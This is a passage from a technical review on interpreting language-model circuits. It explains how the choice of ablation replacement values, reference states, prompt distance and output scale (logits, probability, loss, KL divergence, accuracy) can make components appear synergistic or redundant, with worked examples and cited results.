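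### Super-additive damage read as redundancy

Other papers use the word in the direction the proof supports. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) built a 12-layer language model in which a quarter of each feed-forward layer's parameters are in units that compute soft versions of "A and B" and "A and not B". Removing these logic blocks from all layers raised the model's loss by 5.16 nats (loss measured with natural logarithms), whereas the increases from removing them from one layer at a time added up to about 3.5. Oskin describes the blocks as a distributed, redundant pathway.

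The separate removals understate the joint damage, which supports redundancy in the replacement sense and contradicts it in the overlap sense. The figures don't show which layers replace which. Layer 0 accounts for 2.23 nats of the summed single removals, which leaves about 1.3 for the other eleven layers. Removing all eleven once layer 0 is gone adds 2.93 nats of damage. The extra damage could arise because the later layers replace one another or because they replace layer 0. Removing the eleven later layers while leaving layer 0 intact would help distinguish these possibilities.

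A network may also tolerate one small disturbance and break down under many, even if no component duplicates another's function. This is redundancy in the formal sense, because the network can spare any one component, but it does not identify specific backups. A control group shows whether the effect is particular to the chosen components. When Oskin removed an equal number of ordinary feed-forward units at random, the loss rose by 4.63 nats, nearly as much as for the logic blocks. We can't tell whether this damage was also super-additive without the corresponding sum of single-layer effects. Gong and colleagues made that comparison for the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. Removing these components together did nearly twice as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, while the damage from removing a random set of the same size was roughly additive.

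*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports another super-additive case in GPT-2, in a community of heads involved in induction. Induction means continuing a repeated sequence. Replacing the whole community's outputs with their averages did far more damage than the total from doing the same to each of its parts separately.

The size of a reported effect depends on what the drop from joint removal is compared with. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a "superadditivity ratio" of 14.1 for a group of components in transformers trained to sort. Removing the components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8. The ratio is the joint drop divided by the average single drop, not by the sum of the single drops, so ten components whose effects added up would have a ratio of 10. The average result is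 super-additive only if the groups have fewer than about 14 members. In one of the ten training runs, the single drop was 9 points and the joint drop was 14, which is sub-additive for a group of two or more.

### Telling a chain from a floor

Sub-additive damage can arise because both components are necessary, because they lie on one pathway, or because the score has nearly reached its lowest possible value. Such a floor can produce sub-additive damage even if the components are independent. Suppose components 1 and 2 each add 0.8 to an internal total, the rest of the network subtracts 0.6, and the score equals the total but can't go below 0. The intact score is 1.0. It falls to 0.2 without either one of the components and to 0 without both. Removing one component therefore lowers the score by 0.8, and removing both lowers it by 1.0 instead of 1.6. Two components that depend on each other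 could give the same four scores, so no calculation on those scores can separate the explanations.

A stronger joint ablation can show whether a floor hid part of the damage. The researcher removes components 1 and 2 together with others known to matter. If the score falls well below its value with only the pair removed, it had room to fall, so a floor did not hide damage. Sometimes an existing measurement is enough. For AlphaMed-8B, another experiment in the paper implies an intact margin of about 27.6. If both experiments use the same scale, removing the pair reduced that margin by only about a fifth, which makes a floor unlikely.

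A floor effect is still possible for Geneformer, because the autoencoders keep only the 32 largest feature activations at each position and set the rest to zero. Once one removal has pushed a target feature out of the top 32, a second removal can't reduce it further.

As another check, the standalone condition replaces every studied component except component 1, which then computes from what remains. If component 1 still produces much of the behaviour, it doesn't depend on component 2, which rules out a strict chain. If it produces nothing, the result is inconclusive, because the starting score may already be at the floor, where a small contribution would not show. The check adds nothing when N contains only the two components, since removing one already leaves the other alone.

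Supplying a saved clean activation, as denoising does, gives a less direct answer. Suppose head 1 passes information to head 2, which passes it to the output. Corrupting either head breaks this relay, and restoring either one repairs it, because head 2 recomputes correctly once its input from head 1 is clean. Damage and recovery are then both sub-additive. If the behaviour instead needs a separate piece of information from each head, damage is still sub-additive but recovery is super-additive. Measuring both damage and recovery can therefore distinguish a shared pathway from a joint requirement. If the researcher holds head 2 at its corrupted value while restoring head 1, the relay stays broken, but restoring head 2 still repairs it. The relay's recovery is then additive, while recovery under the joint requirement remains super-additive.

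The components' positions can also help interpret the result. *Accordion* (2026) studies language models that run some of their layers a second time, and measures how much the loss rises when these repetitions are removed. For three adjacent layers, 7 to 9, the separate increases summed to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, but removing all three repetitions together raised the loss by only 8.07. The joint increase was 15–33% of the sum across four adjacent triplets, compared with 96–103% across four triplets of layers spaced further apart. A floor doesn't explain the result for layers 7 to 9, because removing all the repeated layers' outputs raised the loss further, by 13.38.

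If all three repetitions were strictly necessary, the ratio would be one third. A ratio of 15% means that removing all three did less harm than the most damaging single removal. According to the paper, a single removal leaves the other repetitions running on a changed path, whereas a joint removal takes them out as well. A repetition that helps in the intact model can therefore do harm once its neighbours are missing. *Accordion* concludes only that adding up the single effects overestimates the benefit of the extra depth, and doesn't call the repetitions redundant.

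### What to state before using either word

A researcher who claims synergy or redundancy should first state the intervention, the reference state and the formula. The intervention is whether the researcher supplied or removed components, and what replaced them. The reference state is the run from which effects are measured, such as the intact model or a corrupted prompt. The formula should show whether it uses a difference or a ratio, whether it keeps the signs of the effects, and whether it compares the joint effect with a sum or an average. The researcher should also state whether higher values are better, because using loss in place of a score reverses every sign again.

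In AlphaMed-8B, removing the heads and neurons together from the intact model lowered the margin by 5.8, less than the 7.6 obtained by adding the drops from removing each separately. The damage from the two removals therefore overlaps, but no run tested whether either group could produce the margin without the other.

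## Choosing the replacement value and the reference state

The definition of v(S) leaves open what takes the place of a removed activation, and this choice alone can reverse the sign of a gap. Suppose two heads each write 1 in favour of the correct answer, and the network answers correctly (score 1) whenever the two values sum to more than 0.5. The scores then depend on the replacement value as follows:

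| Replacement value | Neither head intact | One head intact | Both heads intact | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a replacement value of 0, one intact head is enough, as in an OR relation. A head might write −1 on a prompt with the opposite answer. With that value, a replaced head cancels an intact one, so the network needs both heads intact, as in an AND relation. The value 0.4 could be an average over many prompts. With that value, the network succeeds even when both heads are replaced, so neither head seems to matter. All three rows use the same network and clean prompt.

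### Five replacement values

Zero ablation tests what happens when a component writes nothing, which few components ever do in normal operation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a reference set of inputs and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If later layers rely on the average as a fixed offset, zeroing the head can do a lot of damage even if the head passes on no information about the prompt.

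Each head also has to be zeroed before the attention layer's final matrix multiplication, which mixes the heads' outputs. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested the shortcut of zeroing a slice of the layer's output after this mixing, which doesn't isolate any one head. On a copying task, the resulting effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from zeroing each head before the mixing, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads didn't overlap.

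Mean ablation tests whether a component's response to the specific prompt matters. If the average comes from prompts for the same task, it still includes whatever the component outputs on every prompt, so mean ablation can't detect that contribution. The average may also be a value the component never produces. For example, a head that writes +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half averages 0.

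Resample ablation inserts the component's activation on another, randomly chosen prompt. The component does produce this value, but the value carries information about the wrong prompt. A paired counterfactual uses the activation from a prompt that differs from the original only in the detail under study, so it tests whether the component carries that detail. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a fifth value, the constant vector that keeps the ablated network's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact network, which is found by gradient descent.

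Their argument for it is that replacing an activation can do harm in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing may lead the network to treat the prompt as a different one, or it may combine signals that never occurred together in training. Zero, the mean, a random resample and the best constant all contain no information about the prompt, so they delete equally much. If one of them causes more loss than the best constant, the excess must therefore come from spoofing. Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small in the IOI task:

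| Replacement value | Loss with the best constant, as a share of the loss with this value (median component) | Rank correlation with the paired counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Paired counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation caused about nine times as much loss as the best constant, so most of its measured effect on this task was spoofing. The paired counterfactual came much closer to the best constant, but it isn't a complete deletion because the two prompts share most of their tokens, and the inserted activation can still carry useful information about the original prompt.

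Spoofing can create a positive gap. In the leave-one-out run, a false signal enters an otherwise intact network and does extra damage, which raises the leave-one-out effect. In the standalone run, the one intact component's signal competes with false signals from all the others, which can lower the standalone effect. Components may then look synergistic only because they handle contradictory input poorly.

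Using the best constant reduces this problem but adds another. The constant that works best for component i when everything else is intact may not work best when everything else has also been replaced, and Li and Janson note that the best values depend on the chosen circuit. A researcher can fit new constants for every run. The gap formula still holds, but part of the gap then reflects how the constants adapt. Fitting each constant only once avoids this, but the constants may work badly together and produce a poor empty state.

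### Patching and ablation measure different quantities

Many papers measure a standalone effect by patching in an activation from another prompt and a removal effect by zeroing. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that these two measurements can disagree by any amount, even in a network whose components' contributions simply add up. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts, while zeroing it changes the score by its contribution on the current prompt, and neither change limits the size of the other.

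In the paper's two-component construction, each component contributes −0.5 on the receiving prompt, for a score of −1, and +1 on the donor prompt, for a score of 2. The sign of the score determines the network's answer. Patching either component from the donor into the receiver raises the score by 1.5, to 0.5, and flips the answer. Zeroing either component raises it by only 0.5, to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Each component seems sufficient for the change and neither seems necessary, which Khemais interprets as redundancy.

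However, the two components don't interact in their effect on the score. If the researcher runs the donor prompt and inserts one component's value from the receiver, the score falls from 2 to 0.5, again a change of 1.5. When the same two prompts are used in both directions, the standalone and leave-one-out effects are equal, so the gap is zero. The redundancy appears only in the yes-or-no answer, because one component is enough to keep the score positive. It therefore also depends on the choice of output scale.

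Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values by key. A marker in the prompt showed whether the network should use the displayed key directly or first translate it into another one. Patching the output of the first MLP layer between the two formats produced 104% of the difference in score (the median over 20 pairs) and flipped the answer in 85% of cases. When Khemais ablated the weights feeding that site, the network still answered 57% of the prompts correctly. This shows that a patching score can't predict the result of an ablation. The result is weaker evidence of redundancy, because the ablation caused errors on 43% of the prompts and the search found no second site that was sufficient on its own.

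The two methods disagree because they pass different values to the rest of the network, not because one changes activations and the other changes weights. For a single component on a given prompt, Khemais proves that editing its output weights and overwriting its activation have the same effect if both remove the same directions and later components recompute. In the trained networks, the two results differed by less than 0.00001 logits.

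### What counts as the empty state

The standalone effect depends on the replacement values much more than the leave-one-out effect does, because measuring it requires replacing all the other components instead of just one. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), keeping only one circuit and replacing everything else with zeros preserved 33% of the network's predictions, but using resampled activations instead preserved only 3%. Some components outside the circuit lower the correct answer's logit, so zeroing everything outside the circuit can raise that logit above its value in the intact network.

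This effect can look like redundancy. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes a group of heads in a Llama model that preserved much of the accuracy when the other heads were zeroed, although zeroing the group did much less damage than zeroing the paper's main circuit. The other heads may have been able to do the group's work, or zeroing them may have removed interference. If the network scores higher with only the group intact than with all its heads, interference must be part of the explanation, because substitutes alone couldn't cause that. Otherwise, the researcher can repeat the test with means or paired counterfactuals instead of zeros, which leaves at least some of the interference in place.

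A poor empty state can also hide an effect by pushing the score to its floor. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether circuits extracted from one band of inputs work better on that band than on others. The circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage in every model when the replacement values were resampled activations. The advantage vanished with zeros and was not significant in any model with means. In the larger models, the core shared by all the circuits had an accuracy of at most 0.005 under mean ablation, so the researchers had to measure any improvement from a baseline near zero.

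Even with paired prompts, there are two possible empty states. One is a run on the corrupted prompt, in which the token embeddings and every layer reflect that prompt. The other is a run on the clean prompt in which the researcher replaces the activations of all 144 heads with their corrupted values, while the clean embeddings still feed the MLP layers. A gap measured from the corrupted run therefore includes a head's dependence on embeddings and MLPs as well as on other heads, and using the second state removes all but the dependence on other heads. A head that depends on clean MLP output would look synergistic when measured from the corrupted run but might look independent when measured from the second state.

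### Letting later components respond or holding them fixed

If later components recompute after an intervention, the test measures how the behaviour changes when one part of a working network fails. Holding them at recorded values instead measures the part's direct contribution to the output.

Holding all later components fixed makes a component's gap nearly disappear, however strongly it interacts with other components. Its output can then affect the score only through the residual stream, the final normalisation and the matrix that produces the logits. All of these steps except the normalisation are linear, so the component's direct effect is similar in the clean and corrupted runs. A small gap here shows only that these last steps are close to linear.

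Mixing the two conditions is worse, because it creates a gap where the matched measurements might show none. Suppose a researcher removes a head and lets its backups respond, but measures the supplied head's direct effect with all later components fixed. Later components' responses then affect the first measurement but not the second, so the difference between the two measurements no longer equals a sum of interaction terms.

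The choice matters even within one layer, because an MLP reads the residual stream just after the heads of its layer have written to it. Subtracting the recorded contributions of a head and this MLP therefore misses how the MLP's output changes when the head is removed. Khemais derived a formula for this error and measured the difference between these fixed-activation predictions and the results from ablated networks in 39 subsets of components. The larger the difference, the less often the prediction was right (a rank correlation of −0.83). Khemais withdrew a sharp threshold for separating reliable predictions from unreliable ones because it failed on the full set, though it had seemed to work on the first 14 subsets.

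### Why close prompts make components look independent

When the replacement comes from a second prompt, the researcher also has to decide how much the two prompts should differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues analyze the consequences of this choice. In their terms, denoising measures the pure indirect effect, which is the change caused by the component while everything that bypasses it stays corrupted. Noising measures the natural indirect effect, which is the pure effect plus the interaction between the component and its bypass. The pure effect is the standalone effect and the natural effect is the leave-one-out effect, so the interaction is the difference between them. Judea Pearl used the second name differently in 2001, defining the natural indirect effect as the quantity that denoising measures.

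If the score varies smoothly with the residual stream, the interaction equals

INT = δ_M^T H δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the corresponding change in its bypass. H is a matrix of the score's second derivatives, averaged over the region of the residual stream that the four runs span. It measures curvature, or how much the effect of moving in one direction changes after a move in another. The ᵀ turns δ_M into a row vector so that the product is a single number.

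A gap therefore appears only if the component's output differs between the prompts, the rest of the network differs too, and the score responds nonlinearly to the two changes together. For a given curvature, the gap's size depends on the product of the two changes, so it shrinks faster than the effects do as the prompts become more alike.

Suppose the score is m + b + mb, where m comes from the component and b from its bypass, and both are 0 on the corrupted prompt. If both are 1 on the clean prompt, the standalone effect is 1, the leave-one-out effect is 2 and the gap is 1. If both are 0.1 instead, the standalone effect is 0.10, the leave-one-out effect is 0.11 and the gap is 0.01. The standalone effect falls by a factor of ten, but the gap falls by a factor of a hundred. Someone who tested only the second pair of prompts would conclude that the component works almost independently.

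Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern across tasks. They measured both effects for every attention head and calculated the rank correlation between them, which is 1 if both put the heads in the same order:

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | the two names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
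| IOI | unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

On a gender-bias task the correlation was 0.603. On a task of completing a range of years with a later year, it was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in the much larger GPT-2 XL. A rank correlation is only an indirect measure of the gaps, because it would stay at 1 if the rest of the network doubled the effect of every head. It also gives the many heads with tiny effects as much weight as the few that matter. The comparison between the two IOI experiments is still informative, because only the corrupted prompts differ.

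Swapping the names can hide most of a relevant head's effect. A swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so the output of heads that detect repetition tends to change little, and δ_M is small. Noising with swapped names ranks all four of the circuit's induction heads outside the top 26, while noising with unrelated names ranks one of them second.

The formula also explains why Vig and colleagues could reasonably assume no interaction in their study of gender bias. They found that noising and denoising had nearly equal effects across heads, but their prompts differed in a single pronoun. The interaction is also near zero in 99 of the 129 compiled Tracr programs, but there because the effects of a component and its bypass add. Even in the other 30 programs, when patching a component changed the output for a prompt pair, the interaction was zero in nearly half the cases. Compiled networks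 of this kind are therefore a poor test of whether a method can handle dependence between components.

A close pair of prompts helps isolate one detail, but a small gap on that pair is weak evidence that the components are independent. Researchers can repeat the measurement with a more distant pair, or move the inserted activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for six IOI heads, the gap grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Researchers usually don't control this distance when they ablate a component. More distant prompts also change more things at once, so a larger gap may include dependence on features unrelated to the task.

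### Installing and removing the same feature

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measured both effects with matched values, as the gap between the effects requires. One behaviour they studied was abstention, in which a language model declines to answer a question about something it doesn't know. For each pair of questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown one, they took a direction in the activations that separates the two cases. Installation copies the direction's value from the unknown case into the known case, which should make the model abstain. Removal copies the value the other way. They divided each change in abstention by the natural difference in abstention between the two kinds of question, which puts the standalone effect (installation) and the leave-one-out effect (removal) on a common scale.

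They ran the same test on 147 autoencoder features that help the small model Pythia-70M match a verb to a singular or plural subject. The score was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

| Representation | Installation | Removal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | −0.82 |
| Direction in Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | +0.34 |
| Agreement features, decoder update | 0.946 | 0.951 | +0.005 |
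| Agreement features, encoder-constrained update | 0.799 | 0.981 | +0.182 |

In Llama, inserting the direction's value almost reproduces the behaviour, but removing it has little effect, which suggests that other parts of the network can also cause abstention. In Gemma, the direction needs support that the known-entity prompt doesn't provide. An experimenter who only inserted the value would conclude that the direction is important in Llama and minor in Gemma, while one who only removed it would conclude the opposite.

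The two rows for agreement differ only in how Che and Li wrote the values into the network. The decoder update adds each feature's change along its own output direction. The encoder-constrained update searches for a change to the residual stream that makes the autoencoder return almost exactly the requested values. It matches the features more closely than the decoder update, but it also changes other parts of the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The features look independent of the rest of the network under the decoder update and somewhat synergistic with it under the encoder-constrained update.

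The reference state matters here too. Che and Li also edited an earlier layer of Llama to make unknown entities look known, then restored the direction's natural value while keeping the edit in place. This reversed only 26% of the edit's effect, although installing the value in an ordinary known-entity prompt had transferred 89% of the natural difference. The percentages have different denominators, so they can't be subtracted, but the direction was nearly sufficient in only one of the two starting states.

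Setting a feature to a value outside the range the network produces can make it look sufficient when it isn't. Che and Li set a published "unknown entity" feature in Gemma to a high but natural value, and abstention rose by a statistically insignificant 1.5 percentage points. Pushing the feature beyond every value they observed on unedited prompts raised abstention by 12 points. The published method, which adds a large vector at several tokens, raised it from 33% to 79%. A researcher who compared such an effect with the small effect of removing the feature's natural value would find a large negative gap, and could attribute it to redundancy rather than to the unnatural value.

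### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Patching part of a network's state sometimes changes the output more than patching all of it. This happens when patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. For example, contributions of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3 add up to 1.0, but the first two alone add up to 1.3. A partial patch can therefore produce more than 100% of the full effect even if the components don't interact.

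When the components are directions in a vector space, the negative remainder need not be a separate mechanism in the network. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example in two dimensions. Changing the prompt moves the state by (1, 0), and the score is the sum of the two coordinates, so patching the whole state raises the score by 1. Patching only the part of the change that lies along a direction 22.5° above the first axis moves the state by about (0.854, 0.354) and raises the score by 1.207. The rest of the change, (0.146, −0.354), has an effect of −0.207.

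The second coordinate is the same in both prompts. The partial patch raises it by 0.354 and the remainder moves it back, so the extra 0.207 comes from how the researcher divided the change. This part has a standalone effect of 1.207 and a leave-one-out effect of 1 − (−0.207) = 1.207, so its gap is zero.

Subspaces chosen by training are prone to this problem because the usual training objectives reward a large effect. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, trains a direction so that patching it makes the network give the second prompt's answer. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between the direction in which the state changes and the direction to which the output is most sensitive. If the angle between those two is θ, Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, to a first approximation, the largest possible effect is

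½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. At 45° this is 1.207, as in the example. In the tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, for which the formula gives about 3.3.

In the last state before the output, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. The direction DAS learned there with the standard cross-entropy loss exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. Directions trained from the same starting points to match the effect of the whole state, instead of maximising the answer's probability, typically came within 3% of it, so the training objective caused most of the excess.

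Patching a learned direction can also inflate the measured effect by changing attention in later layers. In a movie review, patching the whole state at one verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced about 9% of the full effect of changing the prompt, whereas patching only the DAS direction produced 86%. When later attention patterns were held fixed, the DAS effect dropped to 9%. The DAS patch had made the last word attend more to the verb, which changing the prompt did not do. Across the 18,221 places in six models that the prompt change reached, fixing attention removed 58% of the excess effect from DAS but preserved 90% of the effect of patching whole states.

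This second kind of excess does involve interaction, because attention responds nonlinearly to its input, but the interaction is between the rest of the network and an artificial state. A gap measured with a learned direction may therefore reveal little about normal processing. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend patching the whole state at the same place as a reference and repeating the learned patch with attention fixed.

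An excess can also arise without any training. For example, replacing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit does more damage than replacing all 144 heads. As a group, the other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact and do harm once it is replaced. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing these 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 in the first case and raised it by 1.08 in the second, which gives them a gap of 1.44 + 1.08 = 2.52.

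## Choosing the output scale

Even with the components, prompts and replacement values fixed, the choice of units for the score can turn synergy into redundancy. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and components A and B each add exactly 2 to the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one, whatever the other component does. In logits, the standalone and leave-one-out effects are both 2, so the gap is zero. With only two possible answers, a logit difference of x gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The gap in probability depends on the starting point, which is the logit difference with both components replaced:

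| Starting logit difference | Neither intact | One intact | Both intact | Standalone effect | Leave-one-out effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.10 | 0.38 | +0.28 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.38 | 0.10 | −0.28 |

A and B each add 2 logits in both rows, but on the probability scale they look synergistic when the starting logit is −4 and redundant when it is 0. The probability curve is flat near 0 and 1 and steep in the middle, so how much 2 logits change the probability depends on what the other component has already added. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

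Two effects are additive only on a particular scale. Multiplying every score by a constant never creates or removes a gap, so researchers can divide the logit difference by its clean-minus-corrupted value, which Tanyel and Ayvaz describe as standard practice, without affecting the result. Only a nonlinear change of scale can create or remove a gap.

### Where each scale flattens

The same two components give these gaps on the common continuous scales:

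| Scale | Gap from −4 | Gap from 0 | Where the scale flattens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 0 | nowhere |
| Log probability of the right answer | −0.46 | −0.46 | near probability 1 |
| Cross-entropy loss | +0.46 | +0.46 | near probability 1 |
| Probability of the right answer | +0.28 | −0.28 | near 0 and 1 |
| Probability difference (right minus wrong) | +0.56 | −0.56 | near −1 and 1 |

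*Beyond Patching* (2026) reports the probability difference alongside the logit difference because the probability difference is bounded and easier to compare across prompts. When there are only two possible answers, the probability difference equals twice the first answer's probability minus 1, so it is nonlinear in the same places as that probability.

Log probability makes components that add logits to the right answer look redundant from any starting point, and so does cross-entropy, which is its negative. A network that assigns the right token a very high probability can lose several logits before its loss changes much. For example, if the intact logit difference is 4, removing A raises the loss by 0.11, while removing both A and B raises it by 0.68, three times the sum of the separate increases. Some of the super-additive damage that Oskin found when removing logic blocks from every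 layer may come from this effect, because the damage was measured as a loss.

KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the intact one, is even more nonlinear. For small changes it grows with the square of the change in logits, so two identical changes that simply add produce four times the divergence of one. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), divides the divergence from removing its top ten heads together by the sum of the divergences from removing each alone. The ratio was 0.96 for one type of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 for two others, which the paper takes as a sign of dependencies between heads. These ratios are weak evidence of such dependencies, because ten heads with equally large effects on the logits that simply added up would also give ratios of 1.27 to 1.48 if the average cosine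 similarity between those effects were just 0.03 to 0.05, at least for small changes.

Accuracy depends only on whether the logit difference is above zero. Suppose components A and B each add 2 to it. If it starts at −3, it rises to −1 with one component and 1 with both, so accuracy is 1 only when both are present, as in an AND relation. If it starts at −1, it rises to 1 with one component and 3 with both, so accuracy is 1 when either is present, as in an OR relation. Thresholding can therefore make components that don't interact in logits look like pure AND or OR pairs. In the sorting transformers of *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, accuracy barely fell after single removals and collapsed after joint ones. A logit margin large enough to stay positive after one removal but not after several would produce the same result even if no component took over from another.

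### What the choice has changed in practice

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared probability and logit difference on the same patching experiments. One experiment restored the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The summed effects at the last token of the subject were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens in probability, but only 1.22 times in logit difference. The choice of scale therefore affects whether a researcher would conclude that the last token matters far more than the middle tokens or only modestly more.

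Measuring effects in probability can miss harmful components, as Zhang and Nanda found in the IOI circuit. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping the names, "Mary" had a probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The cutoff for harmful heads was −0.027, and one of the two negative name movers scored −0.022, so it was not detected. When they used three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the probability of "Mary" was 0.0005 and neither negative head was detected. Logit difference detected both heads in both experiments. Using probability can therefore seriously distort the gap between leave-one-out and standalone effects, because a harmful head's standalone effect looks like zero while its leave-one-out effect does not.

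Zhang and Nanda also found that restoring 3, 5 or 10 adjacent MLP layers together gave a peak effect 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. These effects are measured in probability, and the bend in probability alone can produce such an excess. In the first row of the opening example, A and B together raise the probability by 0.48, 2.4 times the sum of their standalone effects. However, Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across combinations of metric, window size and corruption method, so the bend is unlikely to explain all of it.

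Later comparisons have mostly favoured logits for similar reasons. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three scores for a model's preference for animate over inanimate words, and kept the average logit difference because it was stable across models and the probability-based scores were numerically compressed. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements, the model gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1 on 59% of the examples. On those examples, shifts in probability were negligible but shifts in logits were not. The paper's score sums the probabilities of four words for each verdict before taking logarithms, so unlike an average of logits, it is not quite linear in the individual logits.

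Some findings hold on more than one scale. To find the name movers' backups, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their ablation effect grew once the name movers were removed. When they weighted changes in logits by the intact model's token probabilities, the ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941. Without the weighting, the AUC was 0.905.

### Interactions that no change of scale can remove

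Psychologists encountered this problem decades earlier. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered memory experiments in which recall falls faster in one condition than in another. Psychologists care about recall probability only as a sign of something unobserved, such as the quality of the stored information, and they usually don't know the curve that relates the two. Loftus applied four different increasing curves to the same made-up data. Under two of them, information also faded faster in the condition where recall fell faster. Under the third, it faded equally fast in both conditions, and under the fourth, it faded faster in the other condition.

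Some interactions survive any such change, but an interaction can be removed if i and R, again standing for all the components other than i, each have an effect that keeps its sign whether or not the other is present. Suppose both always help. The score is then lowest with neither and highest with both, and the scores with only i and only R lie between. An increasing transformation can make the gap positive by stretching the top of this range, negative by stretching the bottom, or exactly zero by a choice between the two. The same argument works when either or both always harm.

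It isn't enough for only i's effect to keep its sign. Suppose i always helps, but R helps without i and harms with it. The outcomes, from lowest to highest, are then neither, R alone, both, and i alone. The interval from R alone to both lies inside the interval from neither to i alone, so i adds less with R than without it on every increasing scale, and the gap is always negative.

An effect that is zero in one context but not in the other also survives a strictly increasing transformation, which keeps equal scores equal and unequal scores unequal. The AND and OR tables both have this pattern. In practice, a researcher can't measure an exact zero. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call these cases "borderline nonremovable". They warn that small effects are hard to detect when a score is near its floor or ceiling, so failing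 to find an effect there is poor evidence that it is zero. Thresholding is not strictly increasing, which is why accuracy could produce both tables by turning unequal logits into equal scores.

An effect changes sign between contexts exactly when the absolute value of the gap exceeds that of the sum of the standalone and leave-one-out effects. This check is needed for R as well as for i. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) make the broader claim, in the subtitle of *Buy three but get only two*, that the smallest effect in a two-by-two analysis is always uninterpretable.

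Changing the output scale can remove some interactions but not others. The 118 heads outside the IOI circuit raise the average logit difference when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is replaced, so no increasing transformation of the four average logit differences removes the interaction. For the abstention direction that Che and Li studied in Llama, the four scores are 0, 0.89, 0.93 and 1. A change of scale could remove this interaction, but it would have to stretch the top 7% of the range to the same width as the bottom 89%. The scores are therefore good evidence of redundancy, although that conclusion still depends on the scale.

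Loftus showed that knowing only that the curve flattens as it rises makes more interactions interpretable. Log probability is such a curve in the two-answer case. If two helpful components have a positive gap in log probability, they must also have a positive gap in logits, because the flattening alone would make the gap negative. A negative gap in log probability does not determine the sign of the gap in logits.

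More runs can also settle the matter. Suppose a researcher sets both i and R to low, medium and high strength, for example by moving their activations part of the way from corrupted to clean. Loftus illustrates the logic with invented scores, relabelled here for i and R:

| Strength of i | Strength of R | Score |
|---|---|---|
| high | medium | 0.70 |
| medium | high | 0.65 |
| medium | low | 0.45 |
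| low | medium | 0.35 |
| high | low | 0.50 |
| low | high | 0.55 |

If the contributions were additive on some scale, the top two rows would mean that high i plus medium R exceeds medium i plus high R, and the next two would mean that medium i plus low R exceeds low i plus medium R. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the medium terms shows that high i plus low R would exceed low i plus high R. The last two rows contradict this, so no increasing transformation makes the table additive, even if every effect keeps its sign.

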